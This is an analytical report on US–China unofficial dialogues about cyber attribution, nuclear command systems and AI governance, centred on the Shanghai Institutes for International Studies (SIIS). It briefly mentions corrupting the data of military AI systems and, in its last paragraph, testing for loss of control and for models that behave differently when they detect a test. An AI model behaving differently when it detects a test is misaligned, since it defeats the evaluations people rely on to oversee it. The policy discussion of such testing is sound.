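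Perkovich and colleagues present this largely as a difference in how the two countries approach problems. It probably also reflects their relative strength. Secrecy helps the weaker side, since a rival that does not know what China has must be more careful, and some Chinese experts make this argument themselves. Each side's position also changes with its interests. On the core-NC3 ban, the Chinese participants welcomed a concrete commitment, while the Americans did not trust China to honour it.

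The paper does not settle the dispute. It proposes internal reviews first, then cautious official talks, and restraints later if relations improve. This order lets both governments begin without conceding the point.

### The 2022 study on public accusations

The second study, *Managing U.S.-China Tensions Over Public Cyber Attribution* (Levite, Lu and colleagues, 2022), concerns governments' open statements that a named state or group carried out a cyber operation. The study took a little over half a year, and participants held the discussions by video. The same Hong Kong foundation supported SIIS, and the Hewlett Foundation, an American charity, supported Carnegie.

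This study is weaker evidence of agreement than the 2021 text because of how it was written. Each side wrote three chapters, and each chapter gives only its authors' views. Perkovich and Lu wrote the conclusion, which the participants found "broadly acceptable", though they did not negotiate every word.

No chapter claims that accusations have stopped state hacking. Jon Bateman of Carnegie, who wrote on American aims, thinks they may deter a little but says the evidence is too poor to tell. Authors on both sides also want governments to complain privately before they go public. Scott Collard, a US Navy officer, takes as a model the 1972 agreement under which American and Soviet officials met to discuss dangerous incidents at sea. Fan Yang points to the World Trade Organization, where states must consult before a dispute goes further, and Lu asks for a "buffer period".

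They disagree about how much evidence an accuser should provide. Fan argues that a public accusation should normally rest on a "clear and convincing" case that others can check, with stronger proof for graver charges. The United States says international law does not require it to publish evidence, and American agencies fear exposing their sources. Fan also says that a state is not responsible for an attack merely because it came from its territory. Ariel Levite of Carnegie and June Lee argue that a government that closely monitors its population and repeatedly ignores warnings about hackers is probably at least tolerating them. These views are compatible, because Fan is discussing legal responsibility while Levite and Lee are discussing how likely it is that a government tolerates hackers, but they would lead to different decisions about whether to accuse China.

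Bateman and Lu also disagree about whether American accusations are accurate. Bateman found no US government attribution that had later proved wrong, but noted that a definite answer would require classified information. Lu describes many accusations as flawed, but one of the main examples is a 2018 Bloomberg story about Chinese spyware in computer hardware, which Apple called false. This is a fair criticism of the press, but it does not contradict Bateman, who looked only at accusations by governments. Lu answers that Washington tolerates such stories and sometimes acts on them, so the distinction between press and government accusations matters less to Beijing.

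In 2015 Presidents Xi and Obama agreed that neither government would steal trade secrets by hacking to help its companies. Both sides regard the agreement as a success but explain it differently. Bateman reports that many American analysts credit public accusations, indictments and the threat of sanctions. Xu Manshu credits negotiations between the leaders and their envoys, and argues elsewhere in the chapter that accusations make compromise harder. Both explanations could be right, since pressure may have led to the talks that produced the deal. According to Bateman, American officials and security firms saw Chinese hacking fall after the deal and later return to its old level, and Americans disagree about why.

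Xu's argument that accusations provoke retaliation is weaker. It relies heavily on the order of events, such as Russian hacking that followed reports of American operations against Russia's power grid. The timing is consistent with retaliation, but Russia had many other reasons to hack the United States.

The joint conclusion makes seven recommendations. An accuser should say which law, norm or agreement the other state has broken, and both countries should get better at tracing attacks. They should hold regular talks, and the United States should avoid moralising about spying that it does itself. Intelligence agencies should follow norms of careful "tradecraft", so that criminals cannot reuse their tools. Governments should discuss what penalty a state ought to face for retaliating over an unproven accusation. They should also cooperate against ransomware, which locks a victim's files until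 the victim pays.

The remaining proposal is for a state to complain privately to the state it accuses. The accused state would investigate and report what it had done to prevent a repeat. If it showed no good faith within a set time, the accuser could go public. Levite and colleagues admit that Washington would not give up public accusations without credible assurances that China would act. They left out Lu's idea of a UN attribution body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, the model that Lu and others later favoured for AI in their 2023 report.

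### What later writers made of the studies

SIIS president Chen Dongxiao wrote in the foreword to the 2022 volume that the first study had attracted "high attention" from policy experts and academics in both countries. Chen gave no examples, and readers would not expect a critical assessment in a foreword.

In *Engaging China on Strategic Stability and Mutual Vulnerability* (2022), Perkovich was less confident about what unofficial talks could achieve. He suggested that despite many such meetings, China's top leaders might never have heard what the United States concretely had in mind. Informed observers said one reason was that the US government itself had not decided. Perkovich urged Washington to acknowledge that it is vulnerable to Chinese nuclear weapons, an idea the 2021 study had raised as a way to ease Chinese fears.

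The second study described China as almost always the accused, though it noted that Chinese security companies had begun to make accusations of their own. This account soon went out of date. Six months later, *Rules of virtual engagement* (Lu, 2022) reported that Chinese agencies and companies were publicly blaming the United States for attacks. The European think tank interface now counts China and Russia among the many states that make public attributions. Fan's standard of proof now applies to Beijing's accusations as well as Washington's, including the Ministry of State Security's statement in October 2025 that it had evidence the US National Security Agency had been attacking China's national time service since 2022.

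Fudan scholar Jiang Tianjiao writes in *Chinese Perspectives on Arms Control and Strategic Stability in Emerging Technologies* (2025) that the first study's points did not make their way into US–China policy. The judgement is more credible because Jiang, who worked on SIIS's 2026 report on the Global South, is not a hostile critic. Jiang still thinks the problem is serious, and adds that satellite internet has tied cyber and space systems more closely together.

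Jiang also revives part of the 2021 agenda for AI. Jiang proposes that China and the United States explore a promise not to attack the AI systems within each other's NC3, including by corrupting their data, and work out how to avoid shared military and civilian systems. The promise is a narrower version of the ban that the American experts rejected in 2021. It would be no easier to verify, and a government would still have to decide how much to reveal about which of its systems use AI.

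## SIIS in unofficial talks with Western institutions

SIIS kept meeting Western scholars and former officials after the Carnegie studies, but it has published much less from these meetings. AI is rarely the main subject of the talks SIIS organises, though its researchers also attend talks devoted to AI that other institutions run.

| Date | Meeting | SIIS's part | Place of AI | Public result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
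| 2024 | "Shanghai-Nanjing Plus" tour for Americans | Co-sponsor, with the Hopkins-Nanjing Center | One of two main subjects, with climate change | News report |
| By January 2025 | Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue on AI and national security | One researcher took part, as a Tsinghua fellow | The whole subject | Glossary and reports |
| 27 April 2025 | Track II dialogue on US–China relations, Shanghai | Co-host, with Carnegie China | Technology was one topic | SIIS's summary |
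| 11 October 2025 | "Shanghai-Nanjing Plus" roundtable on technological innovation | Host | Came up in speeches and questions | Organisers' summaries |
| 10 March 2026 | Workshop on AI governance, Fudan University | One researcher attended | The whole subject | Organisers' summary |

### Meetings that SIIS organised

In April 2025, SIIS held a dialogue with Carnegie China, part of the Carnegie Endowment. In its summary, SIIS (2025) names only the two people who opened the dialogue, Chen Dongxiao and Carnegie's vice president for studies, Evan Feigenbaum. The participants discussed US–China relations, China's regional relations, and economic and technological competition. SIIS does not say whether AI came up. Chen hoped for "more concrete results" from joint work, but SIIS reported no agreed text or joint study. The meeting shows little more than that SIIS and Carnegie were still in contact.

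"Shanghai-Nanjing Plus" is closer to an exchange programme than a dialogue between experts. SIIS has run it since 2023 with the Hopkins-Nanjing Center, a joint centre of Johns Hopkins and Nanjing universities. Sixth Tone's *Experts Push for Joint US-China Action on Climate and AI* describes a week in which American professors, postgraduates, think-tank researchers and journalists visited Shanghai, Nanjing and Wuhan. The article is undated but mentions an invitation Xi Jinping made in November 2023, so it must be about the 2024 tour. At the closing roundtable, SIIS's Wang Tianchan said that China and the United States had a common interest in AI safety and could share knowledge between governments and research institutions. Wang thought the United States contributed data and advanced algorithms, while China contributed experience of commercial uses. Neither point is a proposal that officials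 could act on.

SIIS's Feng Shuai moderated the October 2025 roundtable. Three of the five expert speakers came from SIIS, one from Fudan and one from an industrial AI alliance under a UN agency. The American visitors asked about AI governance, along with semiconductors, Europe and climate change. The Hopkins-Nanjing Center's *Shanghai Nanjing Plus 2025 “Exploring Perspectives on US-China Relations” Roundtable Event* (2025) gives the same account, but it follows SIIS's almost sentence by sentence, so it provides little independent confirmation.

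According to SIIS, Chen told the visitors that the institute had conducted joint research with American partners on strategic stability, the international order, Taiwan, and the governance of finance, trade and sustainable development. The reported list did not include AI, but Chen then urged more attention to how AI and other technologies were changing US–China relations.

The British ambassador's visit in July 2026 also touched on AI, but a visit by serving diplomats is not a Track II meeting.

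### SIIS researchers at other institutions' talks

The March 2026 workshop at Fudan dealt with frontier AI, meaning the most capable AI systems. The Safe AI Forum organised it with centres at Fudan and Tongji universities. The nearly twenty participants compared Chinese and American regulation and discussed which kinds of international agreement would suit which risks. Sabrina Shih, a visiting researcher at the Safe AI Forum, set out three ways for China and the United States to verify what the other was doing with frontier AI, based on oversight, proofs or infrastructure. SIIS has not reported anything as specific from its own meetings.

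CGAIG lists Wang Tianchan of SIIS among those who joined the discussion, but not among the main speakers. Lu Chuanying, by then at Tongji, gave opening remarks and moderated a session. The participants reached a "preliminary consensus" on further work, though CGAIG does not say what they agreed on.

Another SIIS researcher, Su Liuqiang, contributed to a US–China working group of the National Committee on American Foreign Policy (2026). Su wrote about the political meaning of a summit between the two presidents, not about AI.

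Lu's part in Tsinghua University's work is the most substantial of these contacts. In January 2025 the Brookings Institution, a US think tank, held a public event about its AI dialogue with CISS at Tsinghua. The transcript, Brookings' *How will artificial intelligence impact security relations* (2025), lists Lu first as a nonresident fellow at CISS and then as a senior fellow and deputy institute director at SIIS. Lu had played in the dialogue's war games, but as a member of Tsinghua's team, and neither Brookings nor CISS describes SIIS as a partner.

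At the event, Lu compared AI with SIIS's older subject, cybersecurity. In Lu's view, governments had spent years discussing norms for responsible state behaviour in cyberspace but could not verify compliance, so they ended up accusing each other of violations. Lu thought AI safety would be easier, because it is more technical and nobody wants AI to get out of control. That may be true of accidents, but if the two governments promised to limit how their armed forces use AI, they would face the same verification problem.

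### Two larger dialogues on AI

Brookings and CISS first met in October 2019 and had held 11 rounds of talks by January 2025. CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026) puts the total at 14 by June 2026. The teams met in third countries, or online during the pandemic, with funding from the Minderoo Foundation, a charity. CISS's deputy director, Xiao Qian, said more than 20 Chinese experts had contributed.

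Chris Meserole, who helped start the dialogue at Brookings, said each side began by writing memos, including on the ways AI systems fail. Meserole thought the memos on failures were the most useful, because a government that believes its rival is ignorant of the dangers has a reason to take fewer precautions itself. The teams then worked through scenarios. Jacquelyn Schneider of the Hoover Institution wrote hers so that nobody could tell which country was which. In later games, Americans and Chinese played on the same side, trying to understand how a mistake by an AI system might escalate a conventional war. The two teams also wrote a glossary of AI terms, published in August 2024.

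The Chinese People's Institute of Foreign Affairs in Beijing runs another dialogue, with more people from industry. *The Third Meeting of the China-U.S. AI Track Two Dialogue Held Successfully* (2025) describes a video meeting on 28 February 2025 about the risks in AI governance. The Chinese side included former ambassador to Washington Cui Tiankai, a senior vice president of the technology company Baidu and several AI researchers. None of the Chinese delegates named in the report came from SIIS. Craig Mundie, formerly of Microsoft, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, led the Americans. Both sides agreed that the subject was important and said they were willing to keep talking.

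Concordia AI's *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024) counted eight AI-focused dialogues between China and Western countries from 2022 to May 2024. Only two concentrated on frontier AI safety, and most participants were foreign-policy and military experts, with fewer scientists and company representatives. Most SIIS researchers belong to the first group, so they would add expertise the talks already had.

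### What unofficial talks can achieve

The best-documented result is a shared vocabulary. Dong Ting of CISS, who joined the working group on terms in 2023, gave the example of "meaningful human control", a phrase two governments could both endorse while meaning different things by it. Dong said the group looked for common definitions and also tried to find out why the two sides defined such terms differently. Xiao cited a precedent from nuclear policy, where the five permanent members of the UN Security Council published a joint glossary in 2022 after ten years of difficult discussion. A glossary does not restrain anyone, but negotiators will struggle to write a rule if they understand its main terms differently.

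Experts can also prepare proposals before officials need them. In CISS's June 2026 report, Qi Haotian of Peking University suggested a channel through which governments could warn each other about dangerous AI incidents. The two sides would exchange only a few facts: when the incident happened, which sectors it affected, how confident they were about its source, whether someone might be disguising it, and what they had done to contain it. They would not use the channel to decide who was to blame. Three months later the two governments agreed to set up an AI incident channel. There is no evidence that they took the idea from Qi, and SIIS and Carnegie had already discussed private warnings about cyber intrusions, but the officials who design the channel will have to answer the questions Qi raised.

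The third argument is that unofficial talks continue when governments stop talking. The two governments held no formal AI talks between May 2024 and September 2026. Brookings and CISS met three times between January 2025 and June 2026 alone, and the Institute of Foreign Affairs held its meeting in the same period. But Xiao said new sanctions made the dialogue harder and tension between the two countries had limited its progress.

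### Objections to them

The participants' lack of authority showed at the Brookings event when a journalist asked how the American and Chinese approaches to military AI compared. Nobody answered at first. Schneider then said that no one on the panel could speak for either country's military. Schneider added that the United States had published its policies, but the participants were still waiting for China to publish its own. Kyle Chan of Brookings similarly argued in China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026) that official talks matter because they show that China's leaders have approved the subject.

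Supporters of unofficial talks can reply that people without authority are freer to explore ideas, and that some of them know how to reach those who have it. Colin Kahl, who led the American team, had been under secretary of defense for policy. Such connections make it possible for the talks to influence policy, but showing that they did requires separate evidence.

Outsiders also learn very little of what is said. Brookings and CISS published nothing about their dialogue for the first few years, and Meserole thinks this helped the participants trust each other. That is a good reason to keep the discussion private, but a weaker reason to publish no results. The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' *Consensus Agreement* (2025) came out of an off-the-record Track II meeting in Beijing that covered AI and semiconductors. SIIS and Carnegie produced something similar in 2021. Without such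 a text, it is hard to tell whether a meeting was productive.

A more serious worry is that Chinese participants come to deliver official messages and report back on what the Americans say. CISS, for example, accepts research commissions from the foreign, science and finance ministries. Former American officials may carry messages too. The talks can still be useful, since a message from Beijing can be valuable when official channels are closed, provided the listener recognises that it comes from Beijing.

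Some evidence suggests that the Chinese participants do not all follow a script. Lu told the Brookings audience that current methods would not lead to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that equals or surpasses human abilities, and stressed that this was a personal opinion. Xiao said Chinese experts argued fiercely about this. But Beijing has little reason to impose a view on a technical forecast. On military AI, Lu said that China was restraining itself from an arms race, which is also what the Chinese government says. Open disagreement on that subject would be better evidence of independence.

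### The official talks since 2024

In November 2023, a month after SIIS's report recommended talks on AI safety and stability, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed to start a government dialogue on AI. Officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. In Lima that November, the two presidents endorsed the principle that humans should keep control over the use of nuclear weapons. Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, later wrote for China-US Focus that this was their first substantive joint statement on AI and national security.

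Accounts differ on what deserves credit for the statement. Kahl said that the Brookings–CISS participants had already agreed on the principle and were proud that the presidents had endorsed it. Andrew Forrest, whose foundation pays for the dialogue, traced the progress to the glossary. Both men have an interest in the dialogue's success. *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, a newsletter article from May 2026, credits the Geneva talks. The dialogue and the Geneva talks could both have helped, and the order of events is consistent with either account.

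Official contact on AI then lapsed until Presidents Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to resume it. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the talks would aim to keep powerful AI models away from non-state actors, and expected them to start within eight weeks. The two governments did not hold a first AI dialogue until September, as part of their trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). During Xi's state visit to the United States later that month, they agreed to establish a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next round in November, and to set up the incident channel, as Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reported.

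Bessent said in November that work on both had begun, according to Sputnik's *美财政部长：美国和中国启动新一轮人工智能对话* (2026). But EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported on 17 November that neither government had said who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. As of early December, it was unclear whether the November round had taken place.

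Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen that month. Afterwards, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The agreement he described is much broader than the 2024 statement, which covered only nuclear weapons. It is also vaguer, and Udinmwen (2026) pointed out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how it would work.

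None of these accounts connects SIIS with any of the official steps. The closest link is Lu, who took part in the Brookings–CISS dialogue while working at SIIS, but that link depends on Kahl being right that the dialogue mattered. The timing of the 2023 report is even weaker evidence, since governments usually prepare a summit agreement well in advance. The May 2026 newsletter's collection of Chinese experts' views on the new talks quoted people from Tsinghua, Fudan and two institutes in Beijing, but nobody from SIIS.

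SIIS may have advised officials privately, but the form of the new talks may put it at a disadvantage. They began under a trade mechanism that the Commerce Ministry briefs the press on, while SIIS takes most of its guidance from the Foreign Ministry. Matt Sheehan of Carnegie wants the two countries to exchange methods for testing whether people could lose control of an AI system, and for testing models that behave differently when they detect a test. Such exchanges would need engineers more than foreign-policy scholars.
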